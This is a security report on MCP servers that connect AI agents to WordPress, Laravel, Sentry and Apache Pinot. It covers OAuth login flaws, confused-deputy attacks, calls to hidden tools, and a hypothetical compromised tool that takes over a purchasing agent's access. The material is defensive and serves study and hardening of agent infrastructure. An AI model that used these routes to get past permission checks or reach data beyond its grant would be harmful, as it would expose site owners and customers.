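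Attackers could also gain administrator access through flaws in the plugin's OAuth login. NVD's *CVE-2026-15988 Detail* describes a flaw in version 3.6.5 and earlier that could let an outsider create a new administrator through cross-site request forgery. In this kind of attack, a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. In late October 2026, Wordfence listed another flaw, CVE-2026-110732, that could let an attacker take over an administrator's account by registering a program with the OAuth login.

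Another WordPress plugin, MountDev AI MCP Connector, has the same design. In July 2026, Wordfence (2026) published a flaw in it with a severity score of 9.8. An attacker without an account could register a program and obtain a token bound to an administrator. That one token gave access to all the plugin's tools and to the site's content, users and settings.

### How many sites, and whether anyone attacked them

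The "100,000 WordPress Sites Affected" in the titles of both Wordfence articles is the number of sites with the plugin installed. Sites were vulnerable to the June 2025 flaw only if the owner had turned on Dev Tools and the MCP module inside it, both of which were off by default. For the October 2025 flaw, the owner also had to have chosen "No-Auth URL". Wordfence states these conditions prominently but does not estimate how many sites met them. The May 2026 flaw affected only sites that had the MCP server on and had installed a release that was the newest for just four days. In each case, the number of vulnerable sites was probably a small fraction of 100,000.

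That argument is weaker for future flaws, because new installations have had the MCP server on by default since version 3.8.8, released on 27 October 2026. Older sites that never stored the setting keep it off. The server still requires a login, but a future flaw in that login could affect owners who have never heard of MCP. In November Meow also added "Beast Mode", a single switch that turns on every MCP tool, including any added by later updates.

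Wordfence's articles on the two 2025 flaws do not report any attacks. For the May 2026 flaw, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-8719* reproduces an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that lists exploitation as "none". It also lists a 0.25% probability that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days, as estimated by the statistical model EPSS.

Such a record is normal for software flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026 and found only a handful with confirmed exploitation. The article's examples are in LiteLLM and Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows.

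Abuse of AI Engine would also have been easy to miss. The plugin had no log view of individual MCP tool calls until version 3.5.3, released on 28 May 2026, after Meow had repaired all three flaws. For its first four weeks, that view labelled some entries as OAuth when the caller had used another kind of login. To check for an earlier intrusion, an owner has to rely on the web server's log and the list of accounts. The list is worth checking even on an updated site, because the updates do not remove administrator accounts that an attacker has already created.

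## WordPress Abilities, Laravel and Sentry: separate permissions for separate tools

For more than a year, AI Engine used one permission for all its tools. WordPress's own MCP software, the web framework Laravel and the error-tracking service Sentry each divide access differently. WordPress attaches a permission check to every function, Laravel passes the caller's account to each tool's code, and Sentry lets users switch groups of tools on and off. Their documentation describes how these designs should work, but not how carefully site owners use them.

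### WordPress: a check in every ability

WordPress 6.9 introduced the Abilities API, through which plugin authors register a function as an "ability". According to the WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026), each ability has a name, a description of its inputs and outputs, an `execute_callback` that does the work and a `permission_callback` that decides whether the caller may run it. If the bookshop's website used the API, one of its abilities might look like this:

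```
wp_register_ability('bookshop/edit-article', [
    'permission_callback' => function ($args) {
        return current_user_can('edit_post', $args['post_id']);
    },
    'execute_callback' => 'bookshop_edit_article',
    'meta' => ['public' => true],
    // label, description and schemas omitted
]);
```

The check depends on both the caller and the article, so a contributor can change their own draft but not a colleague's. It is attached to the function, so other PHP code, a script in the browser and an AI agent all have to pass it.

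The MCP Adapter, an official WordPress package, turns abilities into MCP tools and adds an outer check on who may use the server. By default, any logged-in user passes, according to the adapter's guide *Transport Permission Callbacks*. Another guide, *Default MCP Server*, says the ready-made server also requires the `read` capability, which even subscribers have. The outer check is therefore about as weak as AI Engine's was in June 2025, but a subscriber who passes it still has to pass the check on each ability.

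Developers can replace the outer check with a stricter one, such as administrators only, but if that check crashes, the adapter falls back to admitting any logged-in user. On a server meant for administrators, this fails open, although the guide calls it a secure default because it still requires a login. Only the checks on individual abilities would then keep subscribers out, and a careless author can defeat those with `__return_true`, a built-in WordPress function that approves everyone.

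The ready-made server offers only abilities that their authors have marked as public. Until the summer of 2026, this required a flag specific to MCP. WordPress 7.1 added a general `public` flag for all outside clients, and either flag now publishes an ability through the adapter. Authors no longer have to set both flags, but one who sets the general flag for an ordinary web client also offers the ability to agents, unless they set the MCP flag to false.

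The server gives agents only three tools, one each to find, describe and run abilities, because hundreds of tool descriptions would fill much of a model's context window. Agents therefore run every public ability by calling `mcp-adapter-execute-ability`. A gateway that filters calls by tool name can't distinguish a site report from a deletion, and a user who tells a chat application to always allow that tool has allowed every public ability. Permissions remain separate inside WordPress, because the adapter runs the chosen ability's own permission check before executing it.

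Permission checks help only if the agent's account has limited rights. The WordPress Developer Blog recommends a dedicated account with few capabilities and, for endpoints on the internet, mostly read-only abilities. But its sample settings connect as an administrator, who would pass almost any role check. *Agent Abilities for MCP*, the directory page of a plugin built on the adapter, points out that a WordPress application password works across the whole site and is limited only by the user's role. An agent with such a password could bypass the MCP server and use the site's ordinary API. The plugin's own OAuth tokens work only at its MCP address.

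### Laravel: the signed-in user inside each tool

Laravel is a framework for building websites in PHP. Its MCP package treats a tool endpoint like any other address on the site, so the developer protects it by attaching middleware. Laravel offers OAuth login through its Passport package and simpler tokens through Sanctum, but the developer has to add them, and the first example in the documentation registers an endpoint without a login. The MCP specification makes authorization optional, so if a developer forgets the middleware, the server still works normally but accepts requests from anyone. In a separate security guide, Laravel incorrectly tells developers that the specification requires OAuth 2.1 over HTTP.

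After the middleware has identified the caller, a tool can get that person's account from `$request->user()` and apply the permission rules the site already has. The bookshop's refund tool could contain these two functions:

```
public function shouldRegister(Request $request): bool
{
    return $request->user()?->is_staff ?? false;
}

public function handle(Request $request): Response
{
    if ($request->user()->cannot('issue-refund')) {
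        return Response::error('You may not issue refunds.');
    }
    // issue the refund
}
```

If `shouldRegister` returns false, the server leaves the tool off the caller's list and refuses to run it. The `?? false` makes the function return false when nobody has logged in. `handle` then rejects requests from staff who can see the tool but may not give refunds. A tool can also use the caller's account to limit the data it returns. Laravel's example task list fetches only the caller's tasks, and `look_up_order` needs the same restriction to stop customers from looking up other people's orders by entering their order numbers.

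The package makes these rules fairly easy to test. A developer can use `actingAs` to run a tool as a chosen user and check that it returns an error, so a few lines would test that a customer cannot issue refunds. These tests call the server's code directly instead of going through its web address, so the login needs a separate test.

To limit the rate of calls, the developer adds `throttle:mcp` to the address, a setting that Laravel keeps in version 13. Here `mcp` names a limit that the developer defines, for example 60 requests a minute for each user. At that rate, a customer would need about 83 minutes to try all 5,000 of the bookshop's order numbers, which leaves time to notice the theft but doesn't prevent it. The limit applies to the address as a whole, so a refund counts the same as an order lookup. A stricter limit on refunds would have to go inside the refund tool.

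Laravel's MCP package has a single OAuth scope, `mcp:use`, and does not support custom ones. The security guide calls this intentionally minimal. The scope is limited to MCP but applies to every tool on the server. By default, a manager who connects an assistant to check stock levels therefore gives it access to every MCP tool the manager may use, including refunds.

### Sentry: tools in groups

Sentry collects error reports from running software, and its MCP server lets coding assistants read and manage those reports. The server's tools are divided into groups that Sentry calls skills. Its December 2025 README listed five skills.

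| Group | What its tools do | Write scopes the Sentry token needs |
|---|---|---|
| `inspect` | View projects, teams, issues and performance traces | None |
| `docs` | Search Sentry's documentation | None |
| `seer` | Have Sentry's own AI agent analyse an issue and suggest a fix | None |
| `triage` | Resolve, assign and update issues | `event:write` |
| `project-management` | Create and change projects and teams | `project:write`, `team:write` |

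A user can choose groups in three ways. On the hosted server, a page during login asks which groups to include. Sentry says this keeps the model's context focused on relevant tools, and it doesn't mention security. A user running the server locally can start it with `--skills=inspect,docs`, or turn off one group with `--disable-skills`. A program that connects to the hosted server with its own Sentry token can list groups in the web address, as in `?skills=inspect,triage`. If it doesn't list any, it gets every active group. The local server had the same default in the December README. Sentry now leaves out `seer` by default when the local server connects to a company's own Sentry installation, because such installations don't include that agent.

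The protection this gives depends on who controls the setting. An agent connected to `?skills=inspect` will not resolve an issue by mistake, because it has no tool for that. But a thief who copies its token can remove `?skills=inspect` from the address or send the token to Sentry's regular API. A read-only connection therefore needs both a narrow choice of groups and a token without write scopes, which would stop the thief from making changes.

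The December README explains how to create such a token. Sentry's current documentation for the local server instead lists six scopes to include, three of which permit writing. If someone follows the current documentation and then selects only `inspect`, the token still permits writing even though the server can't change anything.

### Hiding a tool and refusing its call

A server hides a tool by leaving it out of the `tools/list` reply and refuses a call by rejecting the `tools/call` request. A caller can send `tools/call` without first sending `tools/list`.

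Suppose the bookshop hides `issue_refund` from customers but doesn't check the caller's permissions when someone calls it. A customer's chat application shows only `look_up_order`, but the customer can take the request that the application sends, change the tool's name to `issue_refund`, fill in an order number and get a refund. The customer might find the name in the shop's documentation, in open-source code or in a list that a former employee saved, or might guess it after enough tries.

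In its developer note on the `public` flag, WordPress (2026) states that "Exposure is not authorisation" and warns developers not to treat any such flag as a security boundary. The adapter's ready-made server runs only abilities that have the flag, but another plugin can set up its own MCP server and offer unflagged abilities there. WP-CLI, the command-line tool for WordPress, also ignores the flag and lists every ability.

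Refusing calls to forbidden tools while still listing them is safe but wasteful, because the model reads descriptions of tools it can't use and may call one, get an error and try again. Hiding the tools avoids this waste and reveals a little less to an attacker, so well-designed servers both hide tools and refuse calls to them. One such server, documented by the software company Progress, gives each tool a list of required scopes. A client without those scopes doesn't see the tool, and if it calls the tool anyway, it gets an `insufficient_scope` error with directions for obtaining the right scope. An older troubleshooting table, Sentry's *Permissions and Scopes*, likewise has separate entries for a tool that is missing from the list and one that returns "Tool not allowed".

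The server also has to check permissions on every call, because they can change. If an editor loses their job at noon, an assistant that fetched the tool list at eleven can still try to call every tool on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that when a system evaluates permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

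### Role, token scope and server configuration

The three designs rely on different facts about a call.

| Check | Decided by | Examples | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| User role | Who is logged in | WordPress abilities, Laravel tools | Give an agent less access than its user has |
| Token scope | What the user approved for this program | Progress's scope lists, Sentry's API tokens | Establish that the user had the right to approve it |
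| Server configuration | Which tools the operator switched on | `--skills` on a local Sentry server | Treat two callers differently |

Role checks are usually the easiest to add because the application already defines what each role may do, but they give an agent all of its user's rights. Scopes let an administrator give a spelling assistant permission only to edit articles. However, AI Engine's May 2026 flaw showed that a scope can't replace the role check.

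Server configuration is blunt but hard to get around, provided that the caller can't change it. If nobody needs to create accounts through an agent, the operator can remove that tool, and a mistake in the role or scope checks will no longer expose it. A careful server requires all three conditions:

```
allow the call if
    the operator has switched this tool on
    and the user's role permits it
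    and the token's scopes cover it
```

### An invented example with ten tools

In this invented example, a bookshop's staff use an MCP server with ten tools. Six read data, three edit the catalogue and articles, and one, `create_user`, creates accounts, including administrator accounts. Clerks may read, editors may read and edit, and administrators may do everything. The table shows how many tools each role can use.

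| Caller | One permission, all staff admitted | One permission, administrators only | Tool-level permissions | Tool-level permissions and a read-only token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Editor | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Administrator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

A single permission for all staff allows 30 combinations of role and tool. Tool-level permissions remove only five of these: the three editing tools for clerks, and `create_user` for clerks and editors. But the two `create_user` removals matter far more than the rest, because anyone who can create an administrator can log in as that administrator and use all ten tools.

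If a shop gives its 20 clerks, four editors and one administrator the same permission, a thief can take over the whole site by stealing any of the 25 accounts. With separate permissions for each tool, the thief would need the administrator's account. If the administrator's assistant has a read-only token, stealing that token wouldn't be enough.

Restricting the server to administrators, as AI Engine's developer did, protects `create_user` just as well, but it leaves 24 people without any tools. Some of them will probably ask to borrow the administrator's token, and anyone who has a copy can use every tool.

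Read tools are seldom equally harmless, but the counts don't distinguish between them. If one of the six exports the customer list, the shop may want to withhold it from clerks even though it doesn't change any data.

### Official guidance on minimal access

Government agencies and standards groups agree on the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. The most detailed government text of 2026 on agents is the Australian publication, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May as joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends that organizations:

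- limit each agent to the privileges its task requires, in the narrowest scope possible
- restrict tools to an approved list, including their versions
- check identity and authorization for every request at a central decision point
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them
- require a person's approval before such actions, with the system's designers or operators deciding which actions count

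One of its scenarios describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all that access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests. The scenario shows why the agencies care about permissions on harmless-looking tools.

The NSA information sheet on MCP says that even servers with a login often lack role-based rules, such as separate permissions for reading, changing and deleting. It also says that MCP has no way for a client and server to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. Each operator has to build that part, which helps explain why WordPress, Laravel and Sentry arrived at such different designs. The sheet suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, with public data in one group and health or financial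 records in another. The bookshop could likewise separate its customer export from its catalogue search.

MCP's documents recommend that clients request only the scopes they need. Laravel's security guide, which draws on them, adds that small scopes limit the damage from a leaked token and that developers should never use wildcard scopes, which cover everything. It still tells developers to check permissions inside each tool, whatever the token allows. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, includes scope creep, the gradual widening of permissions that were narrow at first, in its MCP Top 10.

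WordPress and Laravel follow the advice to check every call. They do less to keep an agent's access narrower than its user's, and Sentry contradicts the advice by granting every group by default. Some of the agencies' recommendations, such as a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call, are more than a small shop could reasonably manage.

### What separate permissions cost

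Setting permissions for ten tools and three roles takes 30 decisions, one for each combination. Each new tool adds three decisions, and each new role adds ten. AI Engine gained 25 shop tools in one month. With three roles, its developer would have had 75 more decisions to make, as well as tests to write. Sorting the bookshop's tools into groups for reading, editing and accounts would reduce its decisions to nine, but a programmer who puts a new tool in the wrong group gives it the wrong permissions without noticing.

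The rule for unclassified tools matters more as the list grows. Progress advises operators to set a default scope, so that a forgotten tool still requires some permission. Its sample configuration uses a general scope, `mcp_access`, as the default, so anyone with that scope could call a new tool that deletes records until someone gave it a stricter rule. Refusing calls to unclassified tools would be safer, and the programmer would find the omission when they first tried the tool.

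Narrow scopes can also mean more consent requests. If each of the bookshop's tools had its own scope and the client asked for each scope only when it needed it, a task that used six tools could interrupt the user six times. People who see that many requests tend to approve them without reading. One scope for each of the three groups would limit the interruptions to three. A single broad scope needs only one request, but a user who accepts `mcp:use` has in effect accepted any tool the developer adds later. The NSA warns that operators can often change what an approved server does without asking users again.

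Some problems remain even when every tool has the right permission. The NSA gives the example of the GitHub MCP server, where users granted blanket access to their public and private repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Separate read and write permissions would not have helped if the agent needed both, so it needed separate permissions for different repositories.

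A sufficiently broad tool defeats the division. Suppose the bookshop adds an eleventh tool, `run_sql`, which runs any database query the caller writes, and puts it in the reading group because staff want it for sales reports. If the server's database account has write access, a clerk can use `run_sql` to add an administrator to the table of accounts. This bypasses the check on `create_user`, so any of the shop's 25 accounts is again enough to take over the site. A read-only database account would prevent that change, but a clerk could still read every table the account can see. The shop could instead offer a `sales_report` tool that accepts two dates and runs one fixed query.

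## A study of 119 endpoints protected by OAuth

Tool-level permissions work only if the server can identify the caller. Public MCP servers often use an OAuth login for this, and a flaw in the login can let a stranger obtain a customer's token and, with it, access to every tool and record the customer may use. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on about 30% of the 7,973 MCP servers in their census and tested 119 of these logins. All 119 had at least one flaw by the team's definitions, though many of the flaws are harmless unless combined with another.

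### How an OAuth login works

Suppose Maria, a customer of the bookshop, wants ExampleChat on her laptop to look up her orders. The shop runs its own authorization server, which logs her in and issues the token.

1. ExampleChat sends a request without a token. The MCP server answers with status 401 and says where its authorization server is.
2. ExampleChat registers with the authorization server. It gives its name and a redirect address, where it wants to receive the result of the login, and gets a client ID.
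3. ExampleChat makes up two random values, called the verifier and the state. It keeps the verifier to itself and computes a hash of it, called the challenge. Then it opens Maria's browser at a link containing the client ID, the redirect address, the state and the challenge.
4. Maria logs in. A consent page tells her which program is asking for access, and she approves.
5. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code and the same state. ExampleChat checks that the state matches.
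6. ExampleChat sends the code and the verifier straight to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier, compares the result with the challenge and issues a token.
7. ExampleChat includes the token in every tool call.

The verifier and challenge make up PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Nobody can feasibly work out the verifier from its hash, so a thief who sees the link and steals the code in step 5 still can't get a token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to stop if the authorization server doesn't announce support for it.

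PKCE proves only that the program redeeming the code also started the login. If an attacker writes the link and persuades Maria to click it, the attacker has chosen the verifier and can therefore redeem the code. To prevent this, the server must send codes only to an address that belongs to the program named in the link, and the consent page must show Maria who is actually requesting access.

### Three features of MCP logins

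Zhou and colleagues found three features that make those two checks harder for MCP servers than for an ordinary website.

MCP clients often run on users' machines, where a developer can't keep a password secret. A website that offers "Log in with GitHub" can prove its identity to GitHub with a password stored on the website's server. If ExampleChat's developer put such a password in the program, anyone who downloaded ExampleChat could extract it.

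MCP servers also deal with previously unknown clients. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application by hand with each service it uses. MCP users can paste the address of any server into any client, so the specification offered dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself by sending a request. MCP's maintainers acknowledged in a 2025 blog post that a malicious program can register under the name Claude Desktop and show that name on the consent page. They also complained of clutter, because each installation of a program usually gets its own record.

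Finally, 81 of the 119 servers (68%) were themselves clients of another service and passed users on to a second login, a design called delegated authorization. One reason may be that few existing logins support dynamic registration. For *When MCP Meets OAuth*, Obsidian Security, a company that protects business software, tested 660 authorization servers and found that only 27 supported it. A business whose login doesn't can put an MCP server in front, let unknown clients register there, and connect that server to the existing login under one fixed client ID.

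### How a server can act for the wrong person

The fixed ID can turn the MCP server into a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate access on behalf of the wrong person. Suppose the bookshop's MCP server also lets customers manage their parcels through a delivery company, which identifies the server by the ID `bookshop-mcp`.

1. Maria connects ExampleChat and approves `bookshop-mcp` on the delivery company's consent page. The company stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again.
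2. An attacker registers a program with the bookshop, giving a redirect address on the attacker's website.
3. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts a login for this program.
4. Maria clicks it. The bookshop forwards her browser to the delivery company, which recognizes `bookshop-mcp` and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
5. The delivery company returns a code to the bookshop. The bookshop then issues its own code and sends it to the attacker's website.
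6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can manage Maria's parcels.

The delivery company can't tell the attacker's program from ExampleChat, because both arrive as `bookshop-mcp`. The Model Context Protocol's security guide therefore requires the MCP server to show its own consent page for each new client before forwarding any user. The page must name the client, list the access it requests and show the redirect address. Cloudflare, which hosts MCP servers, gives its developers the same instruction.

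Square, a payments company, had a consent page, but attackers could bypass it. Obsidian Security's researchers approved the page in their own browser, copied the address of the next step and sent it to a test victim. That link skipped the consent page, and Square's main login had saved the victim's earlier approval, so one click gave the researchers access to the victim's account through the MCP server. Square then restricted redirect addresses for new client registrations, but the attack still worked through clients registered before the fix.

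The remedy is to store a cookie in the browser that approves the page and check for it when the browser returns from the second login. Maria's browser wouldn't have the attacker's cookie, so the check would fail. Obsidian Security found that an attacker who controls any subdomain of the same site can get around this check too, by planting a cookie from there. Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` prevents this, because browsers don't accept such cookies from a subdomain.

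The same problem has appeared in FastMCP, a widely used framework for building MCP servers. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), FastMCP did not properly verify consent when GitHub returned a code, and GitHub skips its consent page for programs a user has already approved. The flaw has a severity score of 8.2, and version 3.2.0 fixed it.

### From 2,428 servers to 119

Zhou and colleagues began with the 2,428 OAuth servers from their census. They kept only those that advertised an address for dynamic registration, because registering a test client by hand at each of the others would have taken too long. They then removed the servers they couldn't test from start to finish.

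| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| No registration address advertised | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Copy of another server | 387 | 731 |
| No login needed after all | 32 | 699 |
| Registration address did not exist | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or software failed | 207 | 442 |
| Company access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Login finished without involving the user | 7 | 119 |

The team connected to each remaining server with Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a program for inspecting web requests. Their own extension looked for missing protections. It also altered requests, for example by changing the redirect address or reusing a code, to see whether the server would reject them. The researchers read the consent pages themselves. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. The extension raised 379 alerts. The researchers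 checked them by hand and rejected 54, leaving 325 flaws.

The tests covered how a client gets a token, but not which tools the token lets the client use. AI Engine's flaw of May 2026 was in how it controlled that access to tools.

### Nine types of flaw

The researchers sorted the flaws into four categories, one for each of the three MCP features and one for ordinary OAuth mistakes.

| Category, with servers affected | Flaw | Servers |
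|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration, 115 (96.6%) | Lets an anonymous caller register any redirect address | 114 |
| Dynamic registration | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Clients without secrets, 102 (85.7%) | Allows a login without PKCE, or with a version that doesn't hash the verifier | 81 |
| Clients without secrets | Doesn't show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 |
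| Ordinary OAuth mistakes, 34 (28.6%) | Accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Accepts the same code twice | 6 |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Has a missing or predictable state | 3 |
| Delegated authorization, 18 (15.1%) | Uses PKCE with the client but not with the second service | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | Trusts a redirect address that an attacker can edit inside the state | 7 |

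The last column adds up to 335, ten more than the published total. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the main results.

The team obtained nine CVE numbers, seven of which concern open registration. Judging by the ones the paper names, one is for the customer database that required no login, which the team found during the census, so the other eight probably came from the OAuth tests.

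### Which flaws gave away accounts

Two of the flaws can let an attacker receive a code meant for a program the user trusts. One is accepting a redirect address that differs from the registered one. Of the 28 servers with this flaw, 15 accepted any website, while the other 13 allowed only smaller changes, such as a different path on the same site. Seven servers had the other flaw, the editable state. They put the client's redirect address inside the state they sent to the second service and accepted whatever address came back. At most 22 of the 119 servers (18%) therefore had either flaw in its serious form.

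The paper describes an account takeover of each kind. A server for managing database projects had the editable state. A server for editing documents accepted any redirect address and allowed logins without PKCE (CVE-2025-69898). Enforcing PKCE would not have stopped the second attack, because the attacker wrote the link and could have included their own challenge. The paper's claim that the missing PKCE made this attack possible is therefore doubtful.

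Open registration, the most common flaw by far, is harder to judge. In the paper's third case, an attacker registers a program with a server that gives coding assistants access to error reports, then sends a victim a link. The victim still has to complete the consent step. The attack is much easier if the consent page hides where the authorization code will go, as on 72 servers, or if a second service remembers an earlier approval. The study doesn't report how many servers had the second weakness.

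Specialists disagree about how serious open registration is by itself. Parad (2025) argued in *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a post to the mailing list of the group that maintains OAuth, that an MCP server that accepts unknown clients will send people to unknown websites unless its operator approves a list of clients. Aaron Parecki, who helped design the newer registration method, replied that sending someone to a website after they have made a choice is very different from sending them there automatically, and that a server that doesn't trust an address should let the user decide.

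Published severity ratings vary just as much, partly because they assume different outcomes.

- Tenable's *OAuth Dynamic Client Registration Permissive Redirect URI*, the description of a check in a commercial scanner, rates the flaw as low. It considers unwanted redirects and malicious scripts, but not stolen codes.
- Corgea's *n8n has Open Redirect in MCP OAuth Consent Flow* gives a score of 4.7 to a flaw in the workflow program n8n. A user who clicked "Deny" went to the attacker's website, which could then imitate a login page.
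- OSV's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026) gives 7.0 to a flaw in the monitoring program Coroot that let attackers target signed-in users with authorization links.

The remaining flaws are mostly missing safeguards. Authorization codes that work twice and logins without PKCE help an attacker who has already obtained a code. A client that follows the specification always sends a PKCE challenge, so a server that also accepts logins without one doesn't directly expose that client. A predictable state value can let an attacker connect a victim's client to an account the attacker chooses, but only three servers had this flaw. All these flaws are worth fixing, but not every one of the 325 gives an attacker a way to take over an account.

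### How far the 119 represent other servers

The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the census, and the selection favoured servers with the most common flaw. Every server in the sample had dynamic registration because the researchers required it. The 96.6% figure therefore describes servers with open registration that outsiders could test. Even if all 1,118 servers that advertised registration had such flaws, they would make up 46% of the OAuth servers. The paper cites those 1,118 as evidence that developers turn to dynamic registration by default, but the researchers had selected them for that feature.

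The other exclusions could bias the results in either direction. The 316 servers behind company access controls may belong to organizations with security staff, so leaving them out could make MCP logins look worse than they are. The 207 that failed may be neglected, and the seven that finished a login without asking the user could have been among the least secure, so leaving those out could have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues also note that FOFA and Shodan can miss servers behind content delivery networks, which many large companies use.

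Flaws are also common among ordinary OAuth providers, which makes finding one in every MCP server less remarkable. The paper mentions an earlier test of 100 such providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. In that test, 43% of the providers that supported PKCE could be made to proceed without it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that MCP servers do somewhat worse on PKCE.

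### Client ID Metadata Documents

The specification now prefers a registration method called Client ID Metadata Documents. The client's developer publishes a small file on the web, and the file's address becomes the client ID. ExampleChat's might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://chat.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "ExampleChat",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
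}
```

When Maria logs in, the authorization server fetches the file, checks that the ID in it matches the file's address, and accepts only the redirect addresses the file lists. An attacker can still use ExampleChat's ID in a link but can't add a website to the redirect addresses in ExampleChat's file. The attacker could publish another file under the name ExampleChat, but its ID would contain the attacker's own domain. Carleton and Parecki (2025), who proposed this method in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, point out that a server can accept every domain or only those it trusts.

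This deals with invented client IDs and makes malicious registrations easier to spot and block. It also gives the server a reliable list to check redirect addresses against, though the server still has to check them. It does not fix missing PKCE, reusable codes or an editable state.

It also fails against a malicious program on Maria's laptop. That program can use ExampleChat's ID and listen at the same local address to receive the code, while the consent page correctly shows the name registered to that ID, "ExampleChat". The specification requires authorization servers to display the host in the redirect address and recommends an extra warning when a client lists only local redirect addresses. The maintainers have also discussed having the developer's server sign a statement that each copy of the program is genuine. Fetching files from addresses that strangers supply creates a new risk of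 SSRF, so the authorization server has to refuse internal addresses.

Version 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already recommended the newer method and made dynamic registration optional. Zhou and colleagues also recommend the newer method but describe it as only permitted. Dynamic registration is now deprecated. It still works, but the protocol's maintainers will remove it in a later version. When Obsidian Security looked, only three of 78 MCP authorization servers supported the newer method.

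Adding support for metadata documents doesn't turn off dynamic registration. Clients that follow the Model Context Protocol's registration rules try a metadata document first, but an attacker can go straight to dynamic registration if the server still accepts it. Operators who need dynamic registration for older clients can limit redirect addresses to local ones, known applications and approved websites. As Square found, they also have to apply the limit to clients that registered before it took effect.

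## Apache Pinot and other data servers: strangers using the server's own access

A login identifies who is calling an MCP server, but the server usually connects to its database with one account for all callers. Anyone who can call a tool can therefore run a query with that account's access without learning its password. Changing the password every week does not prevent this, because the server always uses the current one.

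This is another form of the confused deputy problem, and Wiz's researchers found that it exposed company data to anonymous callers. How much a caller can do depends on the rights of the server's account. *제출 #836490* (BlackBird_BB, 2026), a user report submitted to the vulnerability database VulDB, describes an SQL injection flaw in an MCP server for MySQL databases. Injected commands ran with all the rights of the server's account, which the report says is typically root, the account with full privileges.

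### Apache Pinot: three defaults that opened the database

Apache Pinot is a database for analysing data that arrives continuously, such as clicks on a website. The company StarTree publishes an MCP server for it, called mcp-pinot. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), a copy of the full advisory for CVE-2026-49257, traces the flaw to three defaults in version 3.0.1 and earlier:

- OAuth was off unless the operator turned it on.
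- With OAuth off, the program started without any login, and the framework underneath, FastMCP, still offered every tool.
- The HTTP server listened on every network interface (0.0.0.0), port 8080.

Each default is defensible by itself. A programmer trying the server on a laptop doesn't need a login, and a server in a container often has to listen on 0.0.0.0 before anything outside the container can reach it. But an operator who followed the published instructions for HTTP got both defaults, so anyone who could reach the server could use it without a login. The server forwarded every call to Pinot with its own token or password, which typically belonged to a privileged account.

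| Tools | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|
| `read_query` | Read any table, unless the operator had set a filter |
| `list_tables` and seven tools for metadata | Learn which tables exist and how Pinot stores them |
| `create_schema`, `update_schema` | Create or change the definitions of a table's columns |
| `create_table_config`, `update_table_config` | Create or change a table's settings |
| `reload_table_filters` | Reload the filter file and see its old and new contents |
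| `test_connection` | See the database's address and the login method the server uses |

(The advisory counts 14 tools but names 15.)

The Pinot flaw's score of 10.0 is slightly above nginx-ui's 9.8, although both scores assume an attacker without an account. It is higher because the Pinot flaw was in one system and gave access to another, the database cluster, which CVSS treats as more serious. According to the advisory, strangers could change schemas and settings only if the server's account had permission to. The score therefore overstates the danger for operators who had given the server a limited account.

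The dates below come from OSV and from Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites and whose researchers first reported the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Akamai contacts StarTree |
| 14 October 2025 | StarTree adds OAuth as an option |
| 4 May 2026 | Somebody opens a public issue about the flaws on GitHub |
| 23 May 2026 | An independent researcher reports that OAuth is still off by default |
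| 25 May 2026 | StarTree releases version 3.1.0 with safe defaults |
| 18 June 2026 | The CVE record appears |

For more than seven months, mcp-pinot had a login that most new installations presumably didn't use. The advisory covers every release before 3.1.0, but Akamai lists 1.1.0 as the last affected version, so an owner who relied on Akamai would have wrongly thought 3.0.1 was safe.

Version 3.1.0 listens on 127.0.0.1 by default and does not open to the network over HTTP unless OAuth is on. The supplied Kubernetes configuration follows the same rule. StarTree also replaced the check on `read_query`. The old check required only that the text begin with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading, while the new one parses the text and accepts a single read-only statement. Akamai wrote that the old check could allow "a full remote takeover of the database". The four tools that write schemas and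 settings support that claim better, because reading every table is serious but isn't a takeover.

### Akamai's review of about 300 servers

Akamai found the Pinot flaw while reviewing roughly 300 official MCP servers. Its researchers built an AI-supported program to reproduce and analyse the servers, and looked at how each one identified callers, limited their access and sent commands to its backend. They reported flaws in the servers for Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba RDS.

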